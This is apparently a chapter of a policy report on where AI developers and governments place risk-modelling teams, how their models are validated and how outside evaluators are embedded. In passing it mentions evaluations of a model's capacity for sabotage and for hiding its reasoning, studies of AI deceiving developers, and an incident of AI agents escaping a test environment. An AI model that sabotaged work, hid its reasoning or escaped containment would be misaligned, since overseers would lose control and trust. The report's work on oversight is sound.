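Few developers have published anything that resembles Schuett's design. In December 2025 SaferAI, the non-profit whose modelling method was described earlier, released an assessment of twelve companies' safety frameworks, the documents in which developers set out how they will manage catastrophic risks. The assessment, *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (Stelling, Murray et al., 2025), scores each company from 0% to 100% on 65 criteria derived from risk management in industries such as aviation and nuclear power. A score of 0% means that the framework does not mention the practice, and 50% means that it covers the practice moderately well but with important gaps. Firm commitments score higher than phrases such as "may consider". One researcher made the first set of governance scores, and two others reviewed them for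 consistency between companies.

Nine of the twelve companies scored 0% for a central risk function, meaning one that coordinates all of a company's AI risk management. The chipmaker NVIDIA scored highest, at 50%, because it mentioned risk management teams with the authority to intervene, although it did not specify their roles. The median score for an executive risk officer was 0%. Anthropic scored 75%, and no other company scored above 25%.

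These scores measure published documents rather than practice. A company would score 0% for a capable risk department that its framework never mentions, and could score well for one that it describes but barely staffs. Stelling and colleagues give the example of xAI, which committed to sharing evaluation results but released its Grok 4 model without the document that would normally contain them. They also disclose that SaferAI helped G42, an Emirati technology company, with its framework. G42 came second on governance, partly because it was the only company with a dedicated risk committee at management level.

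Even so, the zeros are some evidence that the structures are missing. A company can name the executive in charge of risk without revealing a trade secret, so if it doesn't name one, that is at least mild evidence that it has no such executive. Many of the missing structures already exist at other companies. The median company scored 20% on governance overall, but a company that matched the best of its peers on every governance criterion would score 75%. That was the widest gap in any of the assessment's four areas.

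SaferAI gave Anthropic 75% for its Responsible Scaling Officer. Anthropic committed to appointing one in the first version of its Responsible Scaling Policy, its rules for catastrophic risks, according to GovAI's *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*. SaferAI scored the May 2025 version, and Anthropic has since rewritten the policy but kept the post with much the same duties. Under the July 2026 version of the *Responsible Scaling Policy*, the officer approves decisions to develop or deploy models, reviews major contracts, checks that the work has enough resources, and receives reports of possible violations.

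Under that policy, internal experts draft the assessment of a model's risks. The chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer receive the draft with colleagues' criticisms and make the final decision. The board and the Long-Term Benefit Trust, a separate body meant to keep Anthropic working for humanity's long-term benefit, are normally told of the decision afterwards, but they must approve the assessment if Anthropic's case for going ahead relies heavily on the argument that other companies' models pose similar risks.

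Stelling and colleagues could not tell whether the officer belongs with those who make decisions or those who challenge them. The officer approves releases, which is a decision, but also reviews contracts and watches over resources, which look more like oversight. Modellers who worked for this officer could inform release decisions very quickly, which is an advantage when release cycles are short. But they might gain little independence, because the policy asks only for "a designated member of staff" and Anthropic could appoint someone who also runs research.

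Requiring joint approval seems to give the officer a veto, but that veto is much weaker if the chief executive can replace an officer who uses it. Anthropic has dealt with another weakness of combining the roles. Staff can report a suspected breach to an executive who does not work for the officer, and a complaint about the officer's own conduct goes to at least one board member.

Microsoft delegates the authority to manage risks to senior executives, and its framework comes under the company's ordinary corporate governance, including internal audit. Stelling and colleagues gave it the highest score of any company for naming risk owners (75%) and for describing its governance to outsiders (90%). Microsoft also has a Chief Responsible AI Officer, but scored only 25% for an executive risk officer because the framework does not clearly define that person's duties. A modeller at Microsoft could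 learn from the framework who makes risk decisions, but not which executive is responsible for challenging those decisions.

Google DeepMind's governance has become harder to judge from outside. Version 2.0 of its framework named three review bodies: the AGI Safety Council, the Responsibility and Safety Council, and Google's Trust & Compliance Council. Version 3.0 replaced these names with "appropriate governance function". The councils may well still meet, but an outsider can no longer tell from the framework who receives the findings or whether the head of research chairs the meeting. SaferAI, which scored version 3.0, gave Google DeepMind 12% on governance.

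A council of this kind also cannot replace a modelling team. Its members review papers that staff write. If all of those staff work in the research line, placing the council outside research doesn't help much.

### Under a board committee

A board can replace the chief executive, which no risk officer can do, but it has limited information. Schuett points out that non-executive directors work part-time and depend heavily on what executives tell them, so they need an independent ally inside the company. He proposes internal audit, but a modelling team that worked for the board's risk committee could be another. People in other industries often complain that auditors step in too late, whereas a modelling team could warn the directors before the company takes a risk.

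Stelling and colleagues gave OpenAI and the South Korean internet company Naver 90% each for board-level risk oversight, and no other company scored above 25%. OpenAI's Safety and Security Committee can demand reports from the company's leaders and reverse their decisions. At Naver, the board or its risk committee makes the final decision. Having power over decisions is different from managing the people who make the risk estimates. Unless OpenAI's committee asks for more, it depends on analysis that reaches it through the research organisation.

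Putting the modellers directly under the committee would fix that, but the committee may not meet often enough to consider each release on time. If it meets every three months and the developer releases a new model every six weeks, at least half of the releases will fall between meetings, and the directors must either meet at short notice or let someone decide for them. Closeness to research was supposed to remove the risk of being late, but under this arrangement the committee's decision could be late instead.

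The team also needs someone to hire a biologist, find computing time and settle arguments about data. Part-time directors won't do this, so an executive will, and that executive may gradually gain the power to set pay and promotion too. In practice, the team reports to whoever writes its head's annual appraisal.

The builders may also become more guarded. A researcher who would casually mention an odd test run to a modeller may hesitate if the directors could hear about it the same day. For most developers, a lighter arrangement may therefore be better, in which the modellers report to a risk officer and the committee has the right to see their full estimates and to meet the team's head without other executives present.

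### Evidence from banks

The best evidence that a reporting line to the board makes a difference comes from banking. After the 2007–08 financial crisis, regulators began paying much more attention to chief risk officers and board risk committees, and researchers asked whether these had helped.

In *Risk Management, Corporate Governance, and Bank Performance in the Financial Crisis*, Aebi, Sabato and Schmid (2012) found that American banks whose chief risk officer reported directly to the board had better share returns and return on equity during the crisis than banks whose officer reported to the chief executive or someone else.

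Ellul and Yerramilli (2013), in *Stronger Risk Controls, Lower Risk*, built an index of how strong and independent the risk function was at American bank holding companies. The index included whether the risk officer was an executive and how the officer's pay compared with the chief executive's. Companies that scored higher before the financial crisis had fewer bad loans and less exposure to extreme losses during it. The link with extreme losses also held from 1995 to 2010.

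Neither study could assign risk officers to banks at random, so a cautious board could have caused both a bank's strong risk function and its good results. Such a board may appoint a powerful risk officer and also tell its lenders to stay away from risky mortgages. The bank would then have come through the crisis fairly well whoever the officer reported to. Ellul and Yerramilli measured the risk function before the losses arrived, but this only rules out the possibility that the losses caused the differences in banks' risk functions.

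There are other reasons to be cautious about applying these findings to AI. Bad loans and a falling share price hurt the bank itself, so its risk officer was protecting the people who paid for the work. Much of the harm from an AI system would fall on outsiders, and a risk function that is good at protecting shareholders might not examine that harm closely. The same problem affects a study Schuett cites of the 500 largest companies in Denmark, which linked closer adherence to first-line and second-line practices with better financial performance. Banks can also check their estimates against a steady supply of defaults, and AI modellers have nothing like that for catastrophes. Schuett doubts how far results from other industries would carry over, because AI companies focus on research and their technology has a wide range of uses.

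The comparison in Aebi, Sabato and Schmid also doesn't quite test Schuett's design, in which the officer has both reporting lines. The bank studies looked at the head of the risk function, not at where the people who build the risk models sat. They give modest support to letting a risk officer report to the board, but very little guidance on whether to move the modellers out of research. A difference in bank returns also doesn't show whether moving them would make estimates of AI risk more accurate.

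### The Anthropic Institute

On 11 March 2026, Anthropic set up the Anthropic Institute under co-founder Jack Clark, who became Head of Public Benefit. The Institute absorbed three existing research teams. One, the Frontier Red Team, tests the limits of what Anthropic's AI systems can do. It recently used Claude, the company's main AI model, to find security holes in the Firefox browser, and then tested whether Claude could also work out how to exploit them, according to SiliconANGLE's *Anthropic launches an institute to tackle AI risks* (2026). The other two teams study how people use AI and how it affects jobs and the economy.

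Anthropic also said in its launch announcement that the Institute was working on forecasting AI progress. This was probably a small effort, since The Decoder's *Anthropic launches internal think tank to study AI's impact on society* put the whole staff at around 30 people. Still, the Institute now does both capability evaluations and forecasts, two of the main inputs to a risk model. Its head's title suggests an audience outside the company, so the work may mainly inform the public rather than Anthropic's decisions about releases.

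Most of the published evidence suggests that the Institute's intended audience is the public. Anthropic said the Institute's goal is to "tell the world" what the company is learning. In the research agenda it published in May, Anthropic (2026) promises more detailed data on how AI affects work, research on where society most needs to prepare for new threats, and information about how much AI tools have sped up the company's own research. Outsiders need all of this, and some of it can come only from a developer.

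Clark put the chance that an AI model will fully train its successor by the end of 2028 at more than 60%, according to Axios' *Behind the Curtain* (2026). That forecast can help a legislator decide whether to start work on a new law, but it is much less useful to an executive who must decide in October whether to release a particular model. The executive needs to know how likely it is that this model, or the one now in training, can do the dangerous part of the work. A team that writes for the public has little reason to answer that question, and may not be free to publish the answer if it does.

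Some evidence points the other way. In the May agenda, Anthropic promised that the Institute "will shape the decisions Anthropic makes". As an example of releasing technology differently, it cited the threat analyses on hacking that feed into Project Glasswing, a cybersecurity initiative. Whoever drafts an assessment of a new model's hacking abilities probably also consults members of the Frontier Red Team, who are obvious people to ask.

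Colleagues can consult the Institute, but the rules on risk assessment and governance in the July version of Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy don't give it a role. They give roles to internal experts, the chief executive, the Responsible Scaling Officer, the board and the Trust. Under those rules, a release could go ahead without anyone having read the Institute's latest forecast.

The Institute has one more formal route to influence, since Anthropic expects its research to become an important input to the Long-Term Benefit Trust. In April 2026, Anthropic gave the Trust the power to request an outside review of the company's risk reports (Anthropic, 2026). The Trust could therefore request a review after an alarming forecast, and the company could change course in response to the reviewers' criticism. This route is indirect, and the Trust usually sees a report only after the executives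 have made their decision.

On this evidence, the Institute mainly informs the public and has some informal influence inside the company. A documented case of the company delaying a release or changing its safeguards because of an Institute forecast would be a good reason to revise that view.

The placement still suits some purposes. Once a team has published a forecast, its managers can't quietly lower it a month later. Clark is a co-founder, so he can presumably get a hearing from the chief executive when a middle manager could not, although the team would lose that advantage if he left. Anthropic also kept its Public Policy team separate, under Sarah Heck, which makes it a little easier to believe that the Institute's forecasts are not lobbying material.

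Anthropic does gain from the Institute's reputation for candour, though, and Axios called the Institute "a positioning play" as well as a research arm. Findings that could harm Anthropic's interests therefore deserve more weight. A forecast that AI in general will soon become very powerful does an AI developer little harm and may even help it raise money. It is harder for a developer to publish a finding that its next product will make a particular kind of attack much easier.

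Publishing can also reduce the team's access to information. The Institute's great advantage, as Anthropic says, is its inside information. But a research manager with worrying results from an unreleased model might be more willing to show them to a risk officer, who will keep them confidential, than to colleagues who write for the public. A developer can reduce this problem by having its institute send findings to the risk owner first, with a deadline for a written reply, and then publish a version without the sensitive details. Without the deadline, the risk owner could delay publication indefinitely by not replying.

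### What to watch for

A risk-modelling team outside the research organisation has too little access if it first learns about a new model at launch. One test is whether its members can say what the developer is training now and when to expect the first results. The team also has no better access than an outsider if its risk model for a new system relies entirely on documents the company published for customers.

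Modellers outside the research organisation can lose access through delays, even if every request is approved. A log of what they asked for and how long they waited will show this. If full test transcripts took two days to arrive last year and now take three weeks, they will arrive too late for some launches.

Another bad sign is reports that nobody has to answer. Someone judging the placement could check whether the risk owner replied in writing to each of the team's last ten important findings. The risk owner can disagree with a finding, as long as the reply gives a reason. If most of the findings never received a reply, the team has independence but little influence. For a publishing institute, the equivalent check is whether anyone cited its work in the papers for a release, and not just in a speech about it.

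When the team reports to a chief risk officer, its list of scenarios is worth checking every year. If lawsuits and bad publicity have begun to replace attacks on hospitals, the department is going back to protecting the company. When the team reports to a board committee, the minutes are a better guide, because they show whether the directors use its estimates. Directors who do will sometimes ask for an estimate to be rerun with a different assumption, or ask why it has changed since the last meeting. If the minutes only ever record that the committee "noted" the estimate, the directors are probably not using it.

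An institute may publish many good forecasts about the industry but none about its own company's next model. Some of its finished work may also never be published. The head of the institute should keep a dated list of such work, with the name of the person who held up each item, and check whether unwelcome findings are delayed longer than others.

A team outside the research organisation can monitor its technical expertise by counting how many of its modellers have worked on a capability evaluation in the past two years. People with that experience may drift back to research, where the new systems are, and the team may replace them with generalists. The people building the systems will then start to win technical arguments because nobody on the team can tell when they are wrong.

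## Separating those who build a risk model from those who check it

Wherever a risk-modelling team is placed, someone outside it has to validate its models. Even a team that has been moved out of research and put under a risk officer can overlook a scenario or misread a test result, and it may have its own reasons to prefer a high estimate.

### Why a team should not validate its own model

People who leave something out of a model seldom notice the gap when they reread it. If the hospital modellers never considered attacks on the companies that supply hospitals, rechecking their arithmetic won't bring the idea to mind. They also chose the experts, who will give much the same answers if asked again. Once the team has told the chief executive that the added loss is £280m, it has a reputation to protect, even if its manager doesn't care what the result is.

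Builders should still test their own risk models and fix the mistakes they find. But this testing is part of building and doesn't replace an independent check, because in AI, events are unlikely to expose the mistakes that builders miss.

### Why catastrophic risk models are hard to validate

Modellers usually validate a risk model by comparing its predictions with what happened. As Jackson and colleagues point out, insurers can check a flood model against flood records. Nobody has such records for AI catastrophes, and near misses are poorly documented, so only an actual catastrophe would fully test the model.

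Someone checking a risk model can learn only a little from years without a catastrophe. Suppose one model puts the chance of a catastrophe at 1% a year and another puts it at 5%. The probability of ten years without one is about 90% under the first model and 60% under the second, so observing such a decade would raise the odds in favour of the lower estimate by a factor of only 1.5. By then, the AI systems that both models describe would no longer be in use.

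Even for more frequent harms, it is hard to check a risk model against outcomes. With 20 attacks on hospitals a year, it would take about 85 years of records to tell a 5% success rate from a 4% one with reasonable confidence (a gap of two standard errors).

The workshop participants did not solve this problem, but they suggested some partial checks. A checker can vary one input at a time to see how much the result changes. They can also see whether the same inputs still matter most when different experts supply the estimates, though a model can pass both tests and still be wrong.

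A checker can also test part of a risk model by experiment. In an uplift study, researchers measure how much better novices do at a task with help from an AI system. If the model assumes that AI doubles a novice's chance of completing one step, but the novices barely improve, the modelling team has to explain that assumption. The checker should make this comparison before the team feeds the study's results into the model, because afterwards the model will match the results automatically.

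### The checking procedure

There is no standard procedure for AI risk models, but the one below combines the workshop's suggestions with ordinary practice elsewhere.

The checkers review the scenarios first. They write their own list before they read the modelling team's, so that the team's choices don't limit their thinking, and then ask the team about every difference. They also read the team's reasons for leaving scenarios out. In the hospital example, dropping the second scenario lowered the estimated added loss by £60m.

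Next, the checkers find the test result, incident record or expert judgement behind each number and decide whether it supports that number. This goes much faster if the modelling team keeps a register of its assumptions, as the workshop participants recommended, listing the evidence for each assumption and the team's confidence in it. The checkers need full test transcripts as well as scores.

The checkers then choose other experts, who have not seen the first panel's answers, and repeat the elicitation with them. Agreement between the panels is reassuring only if the new experts have different backgrounds, since two panels of former colleagues may share the same mistake. Simulating the second panel with a language model is cheaper, but Jackson and colleagues warn that this is circular, because the risk model is about the same kind of system.

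In the hospital example, the team reported a single figure of 4.8% for the chance of success with AI. The second panel put it between 3% and 8%. The estimates from the five experts behind the team's average had the same spread, which the single figure didn't show.

The fourth step is to vary the inputs. The checkers start from the team's estimate of £280m and work out how far each input would have to move, on its own, to bring the added loss down to the £250m threshold:

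| Input | Team's figure | Figure that gives £250m |
|---|---|---|
| Chance of success with AI | 4.8% | 4.5% |
| Chance of success without AI | 2% | 2.3% |
| Harm per success | £500m | About £446m |
| Attempts per year | 20 | About 18 |

All of these are small changes, so the release decision depends on differences that the experts probably can't resolve.

The checkers should also change inputs together. If the chance of success with AI is 4.6%, the added loss is £260m. If the harm per success is £470m, it is about £263m. Each change alone leaves the loss above the threshold, but both together bring it down to £244m, which is below it. A checker can't test every combination in a large model, since ten inputs already make 45 pairs. They should start with inputs that are likely to rise together, such as the chances of success at two steps that need similar skills. Most current risk models treat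 their inputs as independent, which Jackson and colleagues say is rarely justified.

Finally, the checkers record the disagreements that remain, with the reasons on each side. The modelling team can add a reply but can't edit the record. If the two groups have to agree on one number before anything goes to the decision-maker, the more stubborn group will have too much influence on that number.

### What the decision-maker should be told

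At 3%, the added loss is £100m a year, and at 8% it is £600m. The first figure would allow the release and the second would stop it. It isn't enough to tell the decision-maker that the experts disagree, because someone who wants to launch will hear that as permission. A single midpoint would hide the disagreement altogether. A better note might read:

> The modelling team estimates an added loss of £280m a year, above our £250m threshold. A second panel's estimates run from £100m to £600m. We would be within the threshold only if at most 4.5% of attempts succeed with the system's help. Two of the six new experts think this is true and four do not. They disagree mainly about how quickly hospitals would notice an attack, and a trial could narrow that disagreement within a month. Neither panel estimated losses from attacks on suppliers, so the true figure may be higher.

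This shows the risk owner which fact the decision depends on and what it would cost to learn more. The developer should also have a rule, set before it sees any numbers, for what to do if the doubt remains. Its promise concerned expected losses, so one option is to ask the experts how likely each value is and take the weighted average. If every value from 3% to 8% were equally likely, the average would be 5.5% and the added loss £350m. A stricter rule would require the developer to show that the upper estimates are also below the threshold. Jackson and colleagues say that enforcing a threshold may require conservative assumptions and upper-bound estimates.

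### Effective challenge in banking

Banks have separated model builders from validators for years. The Federal Reserve's *Revised Guidance on Model Risk Management* (2026) calls good checking "effective challenge", which it defines as critical analysis by objective experts who can get a model changed. The experts need enough knowledge to criticise the model, enough independence to stay objective, and enough standing in the organisation for their criticism to have an effect. In the hospital example, an outside professor might have the knowledge and independence but no way to make the team rerun its estimate.

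Three US regulators issued the current version of this guidance on 17 April 2026, replacing a 2011 text known as SR 11-7. The FDIC announced in *Agencies Revise the Interagency Model Risk Management Guidance* (2026) that the agencies had rescinded the earlier guidance, so an AI developer that copies its validation rules from SR 11-7 is using a withdrawn document.

AI developers can draw ideas from the new text, but it does not bind them. It is meant for banks, mainly those with more than $30bn in assets, and supervisors will not criticise even those banks merely for departing from it. It also excludes generative and agentic AI on the grounds that they are too new. It would cover a bank's ordinary statistical risk model, but probably not all of a method that used a language model to simulate experts.

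The regulators' guidance asks for validation to be independent, and gives clashing incentives between development and validation groups as an example of a conflict of interest. It also says that the quality of validation depends on the rigour of the review rather than on organisational structure, which is a fair warning that creating a separate team is not enough. Who a validator works for matters more for catastrophe models than for bank models, because even a badly placed validator at a bank can point to real losses, while a validator of catastrophe models has to rely mostly on judgement.

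A developer could also follow the banks' rule of normally validating a model before its first use. If a bank can't wait, it tells the people concerned what the model's limitations are and considers controls, such as limits on use. Similarly, an AI developer whose risk model hasn't been validated could release its AI system to only a small group of customers until the checkers have finished.

### Three possible checkers

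A developer can ask a separate internal validation group, its internal auditors or outside evaluators to check its risk model. They are good at different things, so a large developer will probably want all three.

| Checker | What it does best | Who can remove it | How failure shows |
|---|---|---|---|
| Internal validation group | Rechecks estimates before a release | The executive above it | Its reviews almost never change a figure |
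| Internal audit | Checks whether the company follows its own rules | The board | Its reports find missing paperwork but never a skipped check |
| Outside evaluators | Tell the public what staff may not | The developer, by ending access | Their reports lack evidence on the most important points |

An internal validation group can see unreleased models and start work during training, so it is the only one of the three that can easily run the whole procedure before every launch. It should not report to the modellers' manager. The group could report to the risk officer if the modellers are in research, but if they already work for the risk officer, it should report elsewhere, such as to the board's risk committee. Its members still have the same employer as the modellers, and often the same interest in the share price. One way to test the group is to plant a few errors in a risk model, as SaferAI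 did in its small trial, and count how many the group finds.

Internal auditors have a different job, which *How frontier AI companies could implement an internal audit function* (Gomez, Buick and colleagues, 2025) describes as giving the board evidence on whether the company's controls work. According to the regulators, auditors in banks generally check that the validation was rigorous rather than repeat it. In the hospital example, they would find out whether anyone validated the 4.8% before the release and whether the risk owner saw the second panel's range, without re-estimating the figure themselves.

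Gomez and colleagues set out four choices for a developer, the first of which is what to audit. Auditors can examine AI models and their safety tests, the surrounding systems such as access controls and monitoring, or governance, which includes release approvals and the power to override them. Audits of AI models give the most direct evidence of danger, but they cost the most, slow down releases and go out of date fastest. Governance audits are cheaper and stay current longer. They also suit checking whether the people who build a risk model are separate from those who check it, which depends mainly on who did what and when.

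The second choice is whether to employ the auditors, hire an outside company or combine the two. Gomez and colleagues see advantages in an internal head of audit who brings in outside specialists, since the company can then limit who sees its most sensitive information. The third choice is how often to audit. Gomez and colleagues estimate that major releases are roughly 110 days apart, so there would be about three releases between annual audits.

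The last choice is how much the auditors may see, from policies and organisation charts to code and logs. More technical access lets auditors reach firmer conclusions but also increases the risk of a leak.

They argue for internal audit from professional standards and reasoning, because they found little evidence that assurance at AI developers goes beyond narrow technical checks. They also repeat a warning from Schuett's later work that auditors may struggle to stay independent in fast-moving companies run by their founders. Having the head of audit report to the board adds little independence if the founder controls the board.

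Outside evaluators depend on the developer for evidence, even though it doesn't control their promotions. Anthropic provides the closest AI example to a full chain of builder, internal checker and outside checker. METR (2025), a non-profit that evaluates advanced AI systems, reviewed Anthropic's pilot report on the risk of sabotage by its Claude Opus 4 model. The reviewers compared each of the report's claims, including the claim that the model could not reliably hide its reasoning, with the evidence.

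For a later model, Claude Opus 4.6, METR (2026) received the unredacted report and a draft of the review by Anthropic's internal checkers. Anthropic answered more than two dozen questions, and METR gave its opinion on the redactions. In another review, of Anthropic's February 2026 assessment of risks from automated research, METR (2026) noted that the assessment relied substantially on evidence that was not public, so a reader without METR's access could not have checked it. METR could judge whether the evidence it saw supported the conclusions, but any outsider would find it much harder to know whether the developer had left something out.

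### Who should build and who should challenge

Some workshop participants thought that developers should have to produce at least the baseline risk models, and that outsiders should validate, challenge or extend them with independent information. This puts most of the work on the people who have the data. It also lets developers be the first to decide which scenarios matter, so outsiders need enough time and money to build their own models.

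METR tried something like this separation in a pilot described in its *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026). It independently assessed the risk from AI agents that Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI were using internally. Each company gave METR access to its most capable internal models and to private information on how it used and monitored them. An outsider who assesses four companies can notice when one makes an assumption that the other three reject.

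Participants also thought that no organisation should provide services to a developer and later audit it. A company that helped build the hospital model would be checking its own assumptions, and would risk losing a customer if it found fault with them. Participants suggested a pool of independent evaluators, and Jackson and colleagues list random assignment from such a pool as a research topic.

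For the wider field, participants saw some appeal in a body like the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change, the United Nations panel that assesses climate research. It draws on many independently built models and gives governments one overall account. But they also noted that because the panel needs consensus, governments that benefit from low estimates can put pressure on the result, and that its reports have tended to understate the pace of climate change relative to the upper range of projections.

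An AI panel would have the same problem. If the five experts in the hospital example had to agree on one figure, they might well settle on 4%, the most common answer, which would lower the estimated added loss from £280m to £200m. A panel that published each model's result alongside the summary would be harder to pressure, though governments might find its advice less convenient.

### Embedded evaluators at Anthropic and OpenAI

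In September 2026 Anthropic and OpenAI both promised to let outside evaluators work inside their companies. Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, made his pledge in an essay on 12 September. Sam Altman promised "employee level" access at OpenAI, according to NPR's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026).

*An update on independent evaluators*, which Anthropic published in October 2026, announced that the company had begun to give the outside evaluator METR employee-like access. Six METR staff have desks, company hardware and roughly the same access as Anthropic's own risk assessors, according to NDTV's *Anthropic Grants Outside Evaluator METR Employee-Level Access In AI Safety Push*. They can't see customer data, legally privileged material or model architecture. Anthropic can require narrow redactions but can't veto METR's findings, and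 METR can object to a redaction in public. METR researchers who work with Anthropic on other projects can't see the team's work, according to Clubic's *Six évaluateurs indépendants s’installent chez Anthropic*, which partly separates METR's checking of Anthropic from its other work with the company.

Anthropic's other evaluators have less freedom. SecureBio, a biosecurity non-profit, is reviewing the chapter on chemical and biological weapons in Anthropic's August risk report. This review is very close to validating a risk model. But SecureBio is in the lowest of Anthropic's three tiers of access, where evaluators need approval to publish. Anthropic says it will consider giving SecureBio more access and publication rights after the review.

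OpenAI announced its agreements with four outside organisations on 16 November. Apollo Research, which studies whether AI systems deceive their developers, has six people at OpenAI for four months, according to its *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026). Transluce has six weeks on site to review OpenAI's own alignment tests, according to *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI*. METR will look for dangerous behaviour that OpenAI's tests missed. Goodfire, which studies the inner workings of AI models, will help debug training runs. ITPro reports that Goodfire's main audience is OpenAI's own researchers, so its work looks more like a service than a check.

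The restrictions at OpenAI are tighter than at Anthropic. Apollo can speak only to staff OpenAI has approved, and its access covers agreed models, periods and questions, according to Infobae's *OpenAI incorporará investigadores externos* (2026). OpenAI can withhold information for security, technical or intellectual property reasons, but agreed not to withhold it merely because it is unfavourable. Sydney Von Arx, founder of the AI safety research group Nightingale, told NPR that no assessor can read OpenAI's internal Slack messages. OpenAI replied that there are no standards for embedded evaluations yet, that assessors can ask to speak to other staff, and that it expects to deepen the relationships.

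Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, praised the choice of assessors but argued that the pilot does not meet Altman's pledge. He is right on the published terms, because an employee who had to ask the company before having a serious conversation with most colleagues would not learn much about how the company makes decisions. Apollo's right to explain its limits in public partly remedies this, because readers will at least know what Apollo could not examine.

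Most of this work checks how AI models behave or whether the tests for them are sound. An evaluator could confirm that every test was accurate and still not know whether the added loss from a release was £100m or £600m. An exception may come in 2027, when Transluce plans to study how OpenAI uses its test results to decide whether a model is ready for release.

### Review after the Hugging Face incident

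Outsiders can also check a risk model after something has gone wrong. Two METR staff and Ryan Greenblatt, a researcher from another non-profit, investigated the Hugging Face attack and published their findings in August. Mother Jones' *OpenAI's "independent assessment" doesn't look independent at all* (2026) reports that they had two days on site at first and six in all. Mother Jones' parent organisation has sued OpenAI. There was so much material that the investigators had to leave much of the analysis to AI agents, which they said had "significantly worse judgment and reliability than human researchers". Greenblatt added that the agents' output was often wrong, overconfident or missing key details.

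The team was candid about these limits, and a quick outside account was better than none. But a developer should prepare for such reviews by keeping searchable records and agreeing on access, so that the investigators don't spend their few days on site working out where to look.

Incidents are especially valuable for validation because they are rare. Suppose that, before July, one modeller had put the chance of AI agents escaping a test environment that year at 2% and another at 20%. The attack would be ten-to-one evidence for the second estimate, far stronger than the evidence a quiet decade could provide for either side in the earlier example. The comparison works only if both modellers wrote down their estimates beforehand. After any serious incident, the reviewers should therefore ask for the risk model as it stood the day before and find out which of its steps failed.

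### Who pays, selects and dismisses the checker

Payment is the most visible of the three. METR does not accept compensation for risk assessments, according to METR's *Featured Research*, but AI companies give it access to, and free use of, their models, which it also needs for its research. Critics have questioned its ties to Anthropic's investors and staff.

Under a different arrangement, Anthropic is paying directly for evaluation work by Faculty, the AI business of the consulting company Accenture. Anthropic and Accenture each expect to invest at least $1bn over five years, according to The Straits Times' *Anthropic picks Accenture for in-house AI safety evaluation*. Under Anthropic's own conditions, evaluators should not depend financially on the company they evaluate. Accenture would survive losing this contract, but the loss might hurt Faculty more. Anthropic says the money should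 come from pooled or government sources in the long term.

On the day of the Accenture announcement, more than 100 AI researchers published a letter with minimum conditions for an evaluator's independence. Under its conditions, AI developers should not own or govern an evaluator, do other significant business with it, or make any payment depend on its findings. The letter is a useful checklist, but an evaluator could meet all of these conditions and still have its position because the developer chose it.

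How evaluators are selected may matter more than how they are paid. According to Mother Jones, Anthropic and OpenAI choose their evaluators, and in many cases OpenAI also approves the individual team members. A developer that knows which evaluators tend to estimate a risk at 4% and which at 8% can get the estimate it wants without pressuring anyone. Randomly assigning evaluators from a pool would prevent this, as long as the developer did not also choose the pool.

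Dismissal is the hardest to see, because a developer can let a short contract expire. An evaluator with six weeks on site may soften its first report in the hope of a second visit. Longer contracts would help, as would a right to publish after access ends. *OpenAI sets out what safety assessors should test* (Constantin, 2026) reported that OpenAI also wants time to fix problems before assessors publish them. This is sensible for a security hole, but the agreement should set a deadline so that a finding about a release doesn't come out months after it.

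The company's head of validation needs the same protection from dismissal as a chief risk officer. If any checker leaves or loses access soon after an unwelcome finding, the board should ask both sides to give the reason in writing.

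## Where governments put risk modelling for AI

Governments have the authority to decide how much risk the public should accept, and some knowledge of how many criminal groups are planning attacks. An outside evaluator can check a developer's risk model but lacks that authority and knowledge. How many risk modellers a government needs, and where they should work, depends on how much of the modelling it leaves to developers.

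### Who builds the models and who sets the limit

Touzet, Papadatos and colleagues (2025), in *The Role of Risk Modeling in Advanced AI Risk Management*, compared five industries in which safety failures can be very costly. They found that national regulators often require companies to model their risks, and that international bodies often specify how. The division of labour is roughly as follows:

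| Industry | Who builds the risk models | Who sets the method | Who sets the limit |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nuclear power | Plant operators | National regulators, following the International Atomic Energy Agency | National regulators |
| Aviation | Manufacturers and airlines | The International Civil Aviation Organization and national regulators | National regulators, when they certify aircraft |
| Finance | Banks | Regulators, following the Basel Committee | Each bank, above a minimum that regulators test |
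| Cybersecurity | Each organisation, or its insurer | No single body; several frameworks compete | Mostly each organisation |
| US Navy submarines | Engineers, for new technologies | The Navy's SUBSAFE programme | The Navy |

The Navy won't certify a submarine based on a probability, because nobody can verify one. It asks for measurements and test results instead. The other industries also have some fixed requirements. For example, an airliner must still be able to climb after an engine fails at the worst moment of take-off, however unlikely that is. Touzet and colleagues want similar guarantees against the worst harms from AI, but accept that nobody can provide them yet, because developers don't understand their systems well enough to prove how they will behave. Until that changes, governments have to rely heavily on estimates, and they need people who can judge whether those estimates are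 sound.

AI currently looks most like cybersecurity, since developers largely choose their own methods and limits. Touzet and colleagues sketch an alternative in which regulators require developers to build risk models, independent experts audit the models, and regulators compare the results with preset thresholds before allowing a release. They offer this as one option and leave policymakers to decide who should mandate and audit the work and whether to publish it.

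Judging by the equation for misuse, a government that chose this option would probably need more than a handful of people who can read a risk model. Police and intelligence agencies know the most about two of the equation's four factors, the number of attackers and how often they try. In November 2026 Andy Burnham, the UK prime minister, told a parliamentary committee that there had been more AI-assisted cyberattacks that month than in the previous six months combined, according to The Straits Times' *Britain’s Burnham warns AI could outpace human control, calls for global action*. A developer sees mainly the attacks that use its own systems, but it knows far more about how much those systems improve an attacker's chances. Someone has to combine the two kinds of knowledge, and intelligence agencies are unlikely to share theirs with a company.

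A government also needs its own modellers because several developers can each honestly report a small risk when the total is large. In the hospital example, an AI system that raised the chance of a successful attack from 2% to 5% added £300m a year to expected losses. Suppose two developers are each about to release such a system. If each assumes that the other will go ahead, each will calculate that its own release adds nothing, because attackers would have a 5% chance either way. Both releases would then fall below the £250m threshold, but expected losses would still rise by £300m a year. Catching this requires measuring the risk against a world with neither system, which neither developer has much reason to do.

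Financial regulators get comparable results from different banks fairly cheaply by writing a severe scenario, such as a deep recession, and making every bank work out how it would cope. A government team could do the same for AI by describing one attack on hospitals, using intelligence reports to fix the number of attackers, and having each developer estimate how much its system would help the attackers. The team would soon see whose estimate differed markedly from the others, but it would still depend on the developers for the figures it most wanted to check.

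### Four possible homes

There is little direct evidence about which part of government suits AI risk modellers best, so this comparison rests mostly on argument. Many of the entries could differ depending on a country's laws.

| Home | Secret information | Access to AI models | Exposure to ministers | Power to act |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ministry | Good, if staff have clearance and the agencies trust them | By agreement | High, since ministers direct the work | Can brief ministers and draft laws |
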